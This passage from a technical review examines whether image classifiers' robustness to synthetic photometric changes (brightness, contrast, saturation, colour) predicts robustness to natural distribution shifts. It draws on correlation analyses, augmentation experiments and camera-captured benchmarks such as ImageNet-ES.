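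Subtracting one accuracy from the other does not remove the influence of clean accuracy. On the invented line from earlier, an ordinary model at 80% loses 11.3 points and one at 90% loses 6.8. More accurate models lose less under both kinds of shift, so the losses correlate. The partial correlation shows how much difference this can make. It removes the linear effect of clean accuracy $c$ from both scores:

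$$r_{sn\cdot c} = \frac{r_{sn} - r_{sc}\,r_{nc}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sc}^2)(1 - r_{nc}^2)}}.$$

If synthetic and natural losses have a correlation of 0.86 with each other, and correlations of −0.90 and −0.93 with clean accuracy, the partial correlation is only 0.14. (These figures are invented, but 0.86 is about what Laugros and colleagues found between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2.)

This may also explain a result that puzzled them. ImageNet-C predicted performance on ImageNetV2 better than their broadest benchmarks did (0.857 against 0.785), contrary to the general trend. Clean accuracy almost fully predicts performance on ImageNetV2, so the benchmark that tracks clean accuracy most closely should be the best predictor there.

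The gains from breadth are small relative to the uncertainty in a study of 21 models, where a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval from about 0.38 to 0.87. The differences between designs are more reliable than that because all the designs share the same models. However, drawing 1,000 benchmarks averages out only the chance variation from the choice of corruptions, not from the choice of models.

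### What counts as a shift for models trained on web images

These studies mostly used models trained on ImageNet, a curated collection in which badly faded or compressed photographs are fairly rare. For such models, an altered test image falls outside the training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that this no longer holds for models trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who wrote *TSS*.) Those pictures already include blur, compression and bad weather, so a high score on ImageNet-C may show only that the model was trained on similar corruptions.

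They give three kinds of evidence. By searching LAION-400M, a web collection of 400 million pictures, they easily found examples resembling each family of ImageNet-C corruptions. They also found that recent models cluster near the top on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, while their scores on six new, deliberately odd distortions vary widely. Finally, they compared the collections by Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network turns every picture into a list of features, and for two collections with feature means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2$,

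$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for the new distortions.

The argument is plausible, but each piece of evidence has a gap. Finding corrupted pictures in the training data doesn't show how common they are. Models may do badly on the new distortions because those distortions destroy more information, whether or not they are unfamiliar. And an FID of 40 is hard to interpret without the FID for unaltered ImageNet photographs, since part of the distance must come from the pictures rather than the corruptions.

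One of the six distortions, the luminance checkerboard, is directly relevant to photometric tests. It divides a picture into a 14 by 14 grid and makes the squares alternately lighter and darker, by up to 255 steps at the strongest level. It counts as photometric because it leaves every pixel in place, but hardly anybody posts such pictures. The best web-trained models averaged more than 97% across its five levels, compared with 63.4% for the best of 19 people and 23% to 25% for three older networks trained on ImageNet. GPT-4o scored 80.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 84.4%, though neither is a current system.

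Web-trained models did not do badly here, so at least some of their tolerance for changes in brightness seems to extend beyond familiar patterns to ones they can rarely have seen. Li and colleagues suggest that processing an image in patches helps, because a model can then handle light and dark areas separately. This would help with a checkerboard but might not help with a tint.

Li and colleagues also used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare how 40 models rank on ImageNet-C and on their new benchmark. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of model pairs that both tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It was 0.66, so (ignoring ties) the tests agree on 83% of the 780 pairs. Li and colleagues stress the disagreements, but one could equally say that familiar corruptions predict performance on unfamiliar ones rather well, especially since the comparison excluded models below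 60% on ImageNet-C, which narrows the range and tends to lower the agreement. However, both tests are synthetic, and the figure is not adjusted for clean accuracy.

### Have the correlations been remeasured?

Two 2026 studies of web-trained models report gains on both image corruptions and natural shifts. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) adapts CLIP while it is in use, which improves results on corruption benchmarks and beats the strongest earlier method by 0.7 to 1.7 points on four natural variants of ImageNet. *CLIP-RD* (2026) trains a small copy of CLIP that scores 1.1 to 2.0 points higher than a comparable copy on ImageNet variants and also makes fewer errors on ImageNet-C. Each paper compares one new method with its rivals, though, and a model that had simply become more accurate would show the same pattern.

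Other results suggest that robustness gains carry over only partly to natural shifts. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), pre-training raised a ResNet-18's score by 19.1 points on data sets with controlled shifts but by 7.7 points on real-world ones. In the same study, large pre-trained models such as CLIP also did well on controlled data but often much worse on real data. This evidence is indirect because the controlled shifts were not photometric sweeps.

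*CNS-Bench* (2025) tested classifiers at seven levels of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption and found that their ranking changes from level to level. Taori and colleagues correlated averages over levels, which hide these changes, and one level might predict natural robustness better than another. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of multimodal models in which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated. If that holds generally, clean accuracy distorts comparisons among these models less than it did among ImageNet classifiers.

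None of these results comes from remeasuring the correlations in Taori and colleagues' appendix, and it is still unsettled whether robustness to brightness or saturation changes predicts robustness to natural shifts in web-trained models. Repeating the old calculation with new models would not be enough to settle this, because two of its assumptions have weakened.

The first assumption is that the models have not trained on images like those in the natural test sets. Taori and colleagues found that some models trained on extra data had up to 29.1 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, but warned that the extra data might also contain paintings and sculptures. Li and colleagues cite later work showing that test sets defined by style do overlap with LAION-400M. If a web collection contains both faded photographs and paintings, models trained on more of it will improve on both a contrast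 test and ImageNet-R. The correlation would then be high because both scores reflect the contents of the training data.

The other difficulty is that the expected accuracy $\beta$ comes from models trained only on ImageNet, whose training images resemble the ImageNet test set. CLIP learned from captioned web pictures, so that test set already differs somewhat from its training data, and CLIP's "clean" accuracy may understate how well it recognises objects in general. CLIP could then lie above the line on new photographs without being especially robust.

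Both problems are smaller when the models being compared share their training data. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes such a comparison of CLIP models with different architectures, which OpenAI trained on the same data, under corruptions that include contrast and colour shift. The missing step is to also test a few dozen such models on datasets with natural shifts and fit a separate line for each training dataset.

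## What happens when models are trained on the transformations

A correlation across models can't show whether robustness to colour changes causes robustness to new photographs, but training can test this more directly. A researcher trains one copy of a network as usual and another on images with altered colours, then scores both on unaltered images from a new source. If the causal link exists, the copy trained on altered colours should score higher.

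Training on the transformations is more informative when it fails to improve accuracy on new photographs. If training removes nearly all of a network's sensitivity to saturation and that accuracy doesn't change, then robustness to saturation isn't enough by itself to improve it. An improvement is harder to interpret, because the network has also trained on more varied images, which could also explain the gain.

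### Three ways of training on tuples

Volpi and Murino compared ordinary training with three schemes that use the same operations as their searches. The simplest applies a freshly drawn random tuple to each training image. The other two collect harmful tuples as training goes on:

1. Start with a set that contains only the identity, which changes nothing.
2. Train for a while, applying to each image a tuple drawn at random from the set.
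3. Search for the tuple that hurts the current network most, using training images, and add it to the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then keep training until the network's error is low enough.

One of these schemes uses random search in step 3 and the other uses the genetic algorithm. For the digits, Volpi and Murino ran 100 rounds of 10,000 weight updates. Each search tried 100 tuples (110 with the genetic algorithm) on 1,000 training images.

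Only 5.2% of the images these networks train on are unaltered. The set has $h$ entries in round $h$, so the identity's share over 100 rounds is the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/100. Clean accuracy on the digits nevertheless stayed at 99.2% to 99.3%. The procedure also uses tuples found early more often. A tuple added after the first round features in about 42,000 of the million updates, compared with about 100 for one added after round 99.

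All three schemes made the networks more robust to the transformations. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the worst tuple that the genetic algorithm could find was 56.5% after ordinary training, 86.2% after training on random tuples, 86.7% after training with random search and 91.3% after training with the genetic algorithm. But the test tuples came from the same list as the training tuples, so these figures measure robustness only to the transformations used in training.

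The same goes, less obviously, for photographic negatives. Volpi and Murino report that their digit networks scored 99% on negatives, against 43.6% for networks trained ordinarily. Solarisation with a threshold of 0, the lowest setting in their list, produces an exact negative, and about 1.4% of random triples contain it.

### Accuracy on other data sets

The more interesting results are for data that the networks were never trained on in any form. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over six networks for the digits and three for the objects.

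| Training and test set | What is different | Ordinary | Random tuples | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to SVHN | photographed house numbers | 36.5 | 39.5 | 47.4 | 48.9 |
| MNIST to SYN | computer-drawn digits in colour | 47.7 | 60.3 | 62.0 | 62.2 |
| MNIST to MNIST-M | photographs behind MNIST digits | 59.0 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| MNIST to USPS | other handwriting | 81.2 | 83.2 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
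| CIFAR-10 to STL | photographs from another source | 46.6 | 50.3 | 52.6 | 53.4 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | new photographs, same procedure | 87.2 | 87.3 | 88.6 | 87.8 |

The largest gain is on MNIST-M, where training on the genetic algorithm's tuples removed 55% of the errors. This shift is synthetic, because each MNIST-M image is the absolute difference between a digit and a patch of a colour photograph. The patch shows through unchanged where the digit image is black and turns into its negative where the digit image is white. The strokes can therefore be lighter or darker than the background and of any colour, which is close to what a model learns from training on tints and inversions. SYN isn't a collection of photographs either.

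SVHN images are natural and differ from MNIST in colour, background and typeface. Accuracy on SVHN rose by 12.4 points, although the network still got more than half the digits wrong. Purely random tuples raised accuracy by only 3 points, so choosing harmful tuples mattered. The choice of search scheme mattered much less. The two schemes were within 1.5 points of each other on every test set, and random search did better on CIFAR-10.1.

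USPS, a collection of handwritten digits from envelopes, should be the control, because Volpi and Murino describe it as differing from MNIST only in the shape of the digits. Yet accuracy on it rose by 2.8 points, with a standard error of about 0.7. Perhaps colour training helps with shape. A more mundane possibility is that USPS images are enlarged from 16 by 16 pixels to 32 by 32, which softens their edges, and the training transformations include sharpness. Sharpness could also have contributed to the 6.8-point gain on STL, whose photographs are shrunk from a larger size.

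CIFAR-10.1 was collected by the same procedure as CIFAR-10, so there is no particular reason to expect its colours and backgrounds to differ. The genetic algorithm improved accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 by 0.6 points, or about a dozen of the 2,000 pictures. Random search improved it by 1.4 points, but the networks trained that way were also 0.4 points more accurate on the original test set.

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy under a shift beyond what its clean accuracy predicts. Training with the genetic algorithm gave the same clean accuracy as ordinary training, 99.3% for the digits and 94.6% for CIFAR-10. The predicted accuracy under a shift was therefore the same too, so the whole gain in raw accuracy counts as effective robustness.

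### One transformation at a time on ImageNet

Taori and colleagues ran much the same experiment on ImageNet and got a nearly flat result. They trained a separate ResNet-50 on each of several corruptions, choosing one of five strengths at random for each training image.

The network trained on saturation changes lost only 1 point of accuracy under those changes, while an ordinary network lost 12. On video, however, the saturation-trained network lost 18 points and the ordinary network 19. Gu and colleagues had found that robustness to saturation changes and robustness on video were closely correlated, but if the first caused the second, the training should have reduced the video loss by far more than 1 point.

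Results on ImageNetV2 look similar:

| Trained on | Clean accuracy (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) | Average accuracy over all corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 76.1 | −0.36 | 42.1 |
| Brightness | 75.3 | −0.28 | 43.9 |
| Saturation | 74.9 | −0.27 | 42.4 |
| Contrast | 72.0 | −0.42 | 40.9 |
| Greyscale | 63.3 | +0.49 | 28.3 |

None of these differences means much. Taori and colleagues list four ResNet-50s with standard training, and their effective robustness ranges from −0.77 to +0.31, so the effects of brightness, saturation and contrast training are well within the ordinary spread. Greyscale training is slightly above that range, but it lowered clean accuracy by nearly 13 points, probably because the network had seen only grey pictures. A gain of less than a point relative to the trend line doesn't make up for that loss.

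The last column shows that the robustness gained in training didn't transfer to other corruptions either. Taori and colleagues conclude that, with some exceptions, a network becomes robust only to the corruption it was trained on.

One odd result goes in the other direction. On the anchor frames of YTBB-Robust, the greyscale network had an effective robustness of 6.9 points and was 1.8 points more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50, despite being much worse on ImageNet. Training on JPEG compression raised accuracy on those frames by 6.3 points. Taori and colleagues offer no explanation and note that such gains weren't consistent across natural shifts. The classes in this set match ImageNet's poorly, which makes its trend line less reliable but can't explain the rise in accuracy.

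Brightness and saturation scores were among the better predictors of natural robustness across models, yet raising those scores by training on the transformations did not improve it. These two findings are compatible. If a network handles altered colours without having trained on them, this may be because of something general it has learned. After training on them, it can score well by learning only those colours, so its score no longer indicates anything general.

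### How close the training is to the test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, examined when training on one image transformation makes a model more robust to another. In a small example, they trained networks on single augmentations (transformations applied to training images) and tested them on motion blur, which was not in the training data. Colour augmentations gave no improvement, but geometric ones helped a good deal because the training scheme overlaid several shifted copies of a picture, which looks like blur.

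To measure such resemblance, they describe each transformation $t$ by its average effect on a network's internal features $\phi$:

$$f(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\phi(t(x_i)) - \phi(x_i)\big].$$

They then draw a large set $\mathcal{A}$ of random augmentations from the training scheme and find the one closest to the test corruption. If $\bar f_c$ is the average of $f$ over random instances of the corruption, the minimal sample distance is

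$$d = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \lVert f(a) - \bar f_c \rVert.$$

A network's robustness to a corruption seems to depend on the corruption's distance from the nearest training augmentation rather than from the average of them all. Suppose that features have a single dimension and that a corruption sits at 10. A broad scheme produces augmentations at 1, 2 and 9, and a narrow one produces them at 5, 6 and 7. The narrow scheme has the closer average (6, against 4), but the broad scheme has the closest single augmentation (9, against 7) and so should give more robustness. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels), error on impulse noise stayed low until the noise had almost vanished from the mixture, so a few close examples were enough.

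Mintun and colleagues applied this distance measure to all 512 subsets of nine basic augmentations, four of them colour operations, on CIFAR-10. For 12 of 15 test corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Solarisation resembles impulse noise because both put bright pixels into a picture, so schemes that included it were much closer to that corruption. The correlation was weak for brightness. They suspect that average features capture brightness badly because pictures already vary so much in it. This is a drawback for photometric tests, because the measure is least reliable for one of the most common transformations.

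If the gains come from training on transformations that resemble the test corruptions, they should shrink on corruptions that resemble nothing in training. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, and matched their difficulty to ImageNet-C's for an ordinary network. The table gives the reduction in error, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training.

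| Training method | On ImageNet-C | On the dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed equally well on ImageNet-C, but on new corruptions Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth of its gain, while AugMix, which covers a wider variety of changes, kept 60%. Five robust models that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline on the new corruptions, so these corruptions aren't simply harder.

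Both sets of corruptions are synthetic, so the study doesn't measure natural robustness, but Mintun and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism might determine when synthetic training helps with real photographs.

### Overlap between training and test

Researchers who want to show that a training method has general benefits usually leave the operations used in their test out of training. In the standard example, *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) passed each picture through three random chains of one to three operations, blended the results and mixed the blend with the original. They penalised the network for giving different predictions for different versions of the same picture. To avoid overlap with ImageNet-C, they removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out a square), and added no noise or blur. They also removed the overlapping operations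 from AutoAugment before comparing it with AugMix. AugMix cut the average error of four networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 29.0% to 12.5%.

These exclusions are much better than nothing, but they work by name. Solarisation stayed in the list, and its closeness to impulse noise came to light only later. Blending can also bring back an excluded operation. Mix 70% of an original picture with 30% of a solarised copy, and every pixel value $v$ that solarisation inverted becomes

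$$0.7v + 0.3(255 - v) = 127.5 + 0.4(v - 127.5),$$

which is the contrast formula with a factor of 0.4 and a mean grey of 127.5. A recipe without a contrast operation can therefore still teach a network about flattened highlights.

Today the overlap between training and test transformations is often much more direct. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026), a paper on training a general-purpose vision model, gives its ranges in the supplement: contrast and saturation factors from 0.8 to 1.2, brightness shifts of up to a tenth of the scale and hue shifts of up to 0.03 of the colour wheel, all drawn independently for every image. If someone tested this model at 20 evenly spaced contrast factors from 0.6 to 1.4, ten would fall within its training range.

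DINOv2's public training code includes strong colour jitter, greyscale conversion and solarisation, and DeiT was trained with RandAugment, which includes contrast, brightness and solarisation changes. These networks came closest to people in Shen and colleagues' brightness test. Their architecture may partly explain the result, but they had also been trained on similar transformations.

Robustness tests and training recipes tend to share transformations because both draw on the same catalogue of augmentations. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) lists colour jitter and changes in brightness and contrast among the elementary augmentations for training detectors. De Silva and colleagues used the techniques from a taxonomy of augmentations as test cases.

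A fair test has to start from a list of every transformation used in training, including pre-training, with its range. A transformation counts as unseen only if neither it nor a close relative is on that list. For a model trained on contrast factors from 0.8 to 1.2, accuracy at 0.9 shows whether training worked, and accuracy at 0.4 shows how well the model generalises beyond the trained range. Neither result should be averaged with results on unseen transformations. If the developer hasn't published the training recipe, the tester can still compare results, but can't call the transformations unseen.

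When retraining is feasible, the best design is to train two networks that differ only in whether the training recipe includes the transformation, and test both on a natural shift. One pair isn't enough to detect small effects. If effective robustness varies between runs as much as it does among the four ordinary ResNet-50s, detecting a half-point gain would take about seven networks per recipe. The variation among those four partly reflects differences between their training recipes, so a well-controlled study might need fewer.

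### Reconciling the results

The positive and negative findings conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different kinds of test. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 each repeat the collection of an existing data set, and colour training helped little on either. Volpi and Murino found large gains on digits, where the new images did differ in colour and background.

The training data also matter. MNIST contains only light strokes on black, so a network trained on it never sees a red digit or a dark one unless colour operations add them. ImageNet already contains photographs in varied light and colour, so a brightness operation adds less. This would also explain why CIFAR-10, another set of ordinary colour photographs, showed smaller gains than MNIST, although sharpness and the number of combinations may have helped on STL. No experiment here separates these explanations.

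Medicine provides a natural shift that is largely photometric. Laboratories stain tissue with slightly different chemicals and scan it with differently calibrated machines, so the same kind of tissue comes out pinker in one hospital than in another. *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked* (2026) trains networks with statistical colour matching, which gives one image the colour statistics of another. In its usual form, the method computes

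$$v' = \mu_r + \frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_s}(v - \mu_s)$$

for each colour channel, where $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the image and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ those of the reference. Across 12 data sets from familiar sources and 7 with a shift, the method did better on average than established augmentations and than methods that aim for more general internal features. An average can hide data sets on which it did worse, but the result is what one would expect if augmentation helps when it resembles the real change.

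Training with colour jitter can also have mixed effects outside classification. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) studies methods that flag images unlike a model's training data, such as a photograph of skin with ink on it. Many of these methods miss a foreign object, such as the ink, more often when it looks different from the part of the image the classifier relies on. Training with light or heavy colour jitter narrowed this gap for some methods, but not reliably, and it may have introduced new trade-offs.

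Some studies that report gains on "natural" changes don't bear on the question, because they use the word differently. Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues, in *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations*, start from the sensible idea that a developer may know what kind of change to expect without knowing its extent. During training, they search for difficult values of specified attributes $\alpha$, such as an object's size or an image's rotation, and aim for network weights $\theta$ that keep the error $\ell$ small even then:

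$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{|\hat\alpha_i - \alpha_i| \le \epsilon} \ell(\theta;\, x_{\hat\alpha_i}, y_i).$$

This resembles Volpi and Murino's training, except that each image gets its own worst case. But the tests use computer-rendered blocks, geometrically transformed MNIST digits and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which are all synthetic shifts in the sense used here.

No test yet combines varied training data with a natural shift in light or colour alone. SVHN changes the typeface along with the colour, and hospitals differ in their patients as well as their stains. Separating these effects requires photographs of the same objects under different, known lighting.

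## Photographs taken under controlled light and camera settings

The closest natural counterpart to a photometric sweep is one scene photographed many times while only the lamps or the camera settings change. The natural test sets that Taori and colleagues used can't isolate the effect of light this way, because the objects, backgrounds and cameras also vary.

### From scene to file

Light from the scene passes through the lens for as long as the shutter stays open, and the sensor converts it into electrons. Let $L_c$ be the brightness of a surface seen through the filter for colour $c$, $t$ the exposure time and $F$ the f-number, which is larger for a narrower lens opening. The average number of electrons in a pixel is then

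$$N_c = \kappa\,\frac{L_c\,t}{F^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant for the camera. The count varies at random with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{N_c}$. This is shot noise, which *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) traces to the discrete nature of light. The sensor's electronics add some noise of their own. The ISO setting controls the gain $g$, by which the camera multiplies the signal, noise included.

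Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022), in *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, set out what usually happens next. The software subtracts a constant offset (the black level) and fills in the two colours that each pixel did not record, a step called demosaicing. It then multiplies the channels so that greys look grey (white balance), mixes them to correct hue and saturation, sharpens the picture, reduces noise and applies a tone curve. Many cameras finish by compressing the result as a JPEG. Leaving out compression and the steps that mix pixels or channels, the stored value is roughly

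$$v_c = 255\left[\min\left(1,\ w_c\,g\,\frac{N_c+\eta_c}{N_{\max}}\right)\right]^{1/2.2},$$

where $\eta_c$ is the noise, $w_c$ the white-balance factor and $N_{\max}$ the number of electrons that counts as white when $g$ and $w_c$ are 1. A photometric transformation starts from $v_c$, after the camera has already added noise, clipped the highlights and rounded the values.

### Where a digital change departs from a physical one

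A brightness factor of 0.6 gives about the right average value for a third of the light, but the wrong amount of noise. If a grey wall yields 1,000 electrons per pixel, shot noise is about 32 electrons, or 3.2% of the signal. It would be 5.5% with a third of the light and 32% with a hundredth, before counting the sensor's own noise. Darkening the file reduces signal and noise in proportion, so the noise stays at 3.2% of the signal whatever the factor. The error is small at a factor of 0.6 but large at 0.12, which corresponds to a hundredth of the light.

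Clipping causes a different error. If two folds in a white shirt send the sensor 1.2 and 1.5 times the light it can record, both are recorded as 255, and a brightness factor of 0.6 turns both into 153. An exposure a third as long would have recorded them as 168 and 186, so the difference between them would be visible. Brightening a file is closer to the physical change than darkening it, because a longer exposure also clips light areas.

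Tinted light multiplies the channel values, whereas Volpi and Murino's channel shift adds a constant to them. If a lamp gives off 50% more red light and the camera keeps its white balance, stored red values rise by about 20%. A wall's red value goes from 120 to 144 and a black tyre's from 10 to 12. Adding 24 to the red channel also takes the wall to 144, but it takes the tyre to 34, so black objects seem to glow red. Multiplication is still only an approximation, because two fabrics that match in daylight can look different under a lamp, and a rule that always changes equal pixel values in the same way can't reproduce that difference.

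The table applies this reasoning to the common cases.

| Physical change | Closest digital change | Main difference | As a test, the digital version is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly longer or shorter exposure | Brightness factor near 1 | A little noise | fair |
| Overexposure | Brightness factor above 1 | Shape of the tone curve near white | fair |
| Shorter exposure, highlights clipped before | Brightness factor below 1 | Lost detail stays lost | somewhat too hard |
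| Very dim light | Very low brightness factor | No extra noise or motion blur | too easy |
| Tinted light | Addition to one channel | Dark areas take on the tint too | too hard for large shifts |
| Even glare or haze | Lower contrast | Real haze thickens with distance | fair for flat scenes |
| Different colour setting in the camera | Colour factor | Exact formula | fair |
| Lamp in a new position | None | Shadows and reflections move | not available |

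These conclusions come from calculations of how cameras form images. A large calculated difference might have little effect on a model's output, so the conclusions need checking against photographs.

### ImageNet-ES: photographing a screen

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, built a darkroom with a large screen, two ceiling lamps and a computer-controlled camera. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes and photographed each with the lamps on and off, taking 202,000 photographs in total. For each picture in the test half, they used 27 manual settings under each lighting condition, combining three values each of ISO, shutter speed and aperture, and took five more shots on automatic exposure.

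The manual settings range from 250 to 16,000 in ISO, from 1/1000 to 1/4 of a second in shutter speed, and from f/16 to f/5 in aperture. Before clipping, the brightest setting gives an image about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest. By comparison, Volpi and Murino's brightness factors from 0.6 to 1.4 correspond to a range of about 6.5 times in light. With the lamps on, a standard ResNet-50 averaged 79% at its five best settings and 4.5% at its five worst.

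An average over all 27 settings therefore depends heavily on extremes that a photographer would rarely choose. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) criticizes studies of synthetic corruptions for often not examining how likely the corruptions are in reality, and using a real camera doesn't remove that problem.

The lamps are a limited test of lighting because a screen makes its own light. Switching on a lamp mostly adds a reflection to the whole picture, much like glare, and doesn't cast shadows inside the displayed scene. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that screens don't reproduce how light interacts with solid objects, and suggest printed photographs or real objects as a more realistic alternative.

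### Printed pictures and a choice of exposure

In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 plastic sheets and photographed them under six combinations of lamp brightness and direction, with the same camera settings as before. This set, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs.

They also tested a method called Lens, which needs no labels. It takes photographs at all 27 settings and keeps the one for which the model is most confident of its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, and "Average" is the mean over the manual settings.

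| Model | Original pictures | Screen: automatic | Screen: average | Screen: Lens | Prints: automatic | Prints: average | Prints: Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 50.4 | 78.6 | 17.6 | 12.0 | 43.3 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 83.1 | 36.2 | 23.6 | 65.1 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 93.0 | 45.5 | 29.3 | 74.4 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 93.1 | 62.8 | 35.3 | 82.9 |
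| Mean of 12 models | 90.7 | 59.8 | 65.6 | 85.6 | 34.2 | 21.4 | 59.8 |

Clean accuracy predicts much less here than it does on ImageNetV2. OpenCLIP-h and DINOv2-g are almost equally accurate on the original pictures, but their accuracy differs by 17 points on prints with automatic exposure. A robustness test could therefore add information about this kind of shift.

On the screen, automatic exposure gave lower accuracy than the average manual setting for nine of the twelve models. Baek and colleagues argue that automatic exposure suits human taste and that models work better with different pictures. Their examples include photographs that people struggle to make out but models classify well. The set-up may also have contributed, because a light meter can easily overexpose a bright screen in a dark room. On the prints, automatic exposure beat the average manual setting for every model.

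Exposure explains only part of the loss. Baek and colleagues calculated how often a model was right on at least one of the 27 photographs of a print. The mean over the models was 77.3%, still 13 points below the originals. Printing, uneven light and rephotographing must account for much of this gap. On the screen, the same measure was 95.4%, higher than for the originals because 27 attempts give a model more chances to be right.

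### Do digital changes help with the physical ones?

In the 2024 study, Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with several kinds of augmentation. In half of their recipes, they replaced half of the pictures with photographs from the validation set of ImageNet-ES, which shows different pictures at other camera settings.

| Augmentation, besides cropping, resizing and flipping | Originals | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
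|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Colour jitter, solarisation, posterisation | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| These plus DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Camera photographs only | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Camera photographs plus all the digital ones | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Training with photometric operations such as posterisation, which reduces the number of shades, raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 0.8 points, a gain that could easily be chance variation between training runs. Training with the camera photographs raised it by 6.2 points. DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy on digital corruptions by almost 6 points but did not improve accuracy on the photographs.

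The comparison favours training on photographs, so it is weaker evidence against digital augmentation than it looks. The training photographs came from the same screen, room and camera as the test photographs, so the network could learn the look of that screen as well as the effects of exposure. The fine-tuning set was also small, with pictures from only 1,000 originals. Digital augmentation did better in another comparison, where the ready-trained ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix beat the ordinary ResNet-50 by 21 points on the screen with automatic exposure and by 19 on the prints. However, Baek and colleagues list the augmented network as pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection, so the extra data may explain some or all of its lead.

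Im, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement Plasticity*, tried to correct the photographs after they were taken. They used seven methods for adapting CLIP while it is in use, which work with many cropped and flipped copies of each test photograph, and added random changes of hue, saturation and brightness to the copies. If the only problem with the photographs was the wrong brightness, some of these copies should have been closer to the images CLIP was trained on.

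On the screen photographs taken with automatic exposure, the colour changes lowered accuracy for all seven methods by 0.3 to 8.1 points. On the prints, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 0.05. Using Lens to choose among real exposures made a far larger difference, raising plain CLIP's accuracy from 49.0% to 82.5% on the screen and from 37.7% to 61.1% on the prints.

Im and colleagues conclude that digital changes can't restore what the sensor didn't record. Clipped highlights would explain the result well, but the experiment doesn't show that they caused it. The digital changes were random, and a careful search for the best brightness factor might have done better. It would also help to know how many pixels in the automatic photographs were clipped.

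Their own method, which combines five well-chosen exposures of each scene, reached 87.9% on the screen. The best single exposure with digital crops and flips reached 86.9%, and adding colour changes gave 86.85%. Most of the benefit therefore came from having one suitable exposure.

All three studies come from the same group at Seoul National University, and the two collections share a camera and a set of test pictures. The results need to be repeated elsewhere before anyone treats them as typical of cameras in general.

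### Changing the processing of raw data

Two cameras can record the same light but produce different files, because they process it differently. Oala and colleagues isolated this processing step by starting from raw sensor data. They photographed blood cells through a microscope and cars from a drone, then processed each raw image in twelve ways, using every combination of three demosaicing methods, two sharpening methods and two noise filters. They trained a network on each of the twelve versions and tested it on all of them.

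Changing the image processing lowered average accuracy on the blood cells from 0.82 to 0.80. Medium-strength corruptions in the style of ImageNet-C lowered it to 0.55. For the cars, the overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 0.71 to 0.65 with different processing and to 0.49 with corruptions.

Oala and colleagues admit that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. The corruptions would have looked milder at a lower setting. More importantly for photometric tests, the twelve versions all use the same white balance, colour correction and tone curve. They differ in the steps that mix neighbouring pixels, so the small losses are not evidence that colour processing is harmless.

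The two tests also ranked the training versions differently. For the blood cells, none of the three best versions under changed processing was among the three best under corruptions. Oala and colleagues take this as a warning that unrealistic tests lead people to choose the wrong model. They may be right, but two unrelated rankings of twelve items would share none of their top three 38% of the time. Because the processing changes reduced performance by only 0.02 on average, chance could also explain much of the ranking under those changes.

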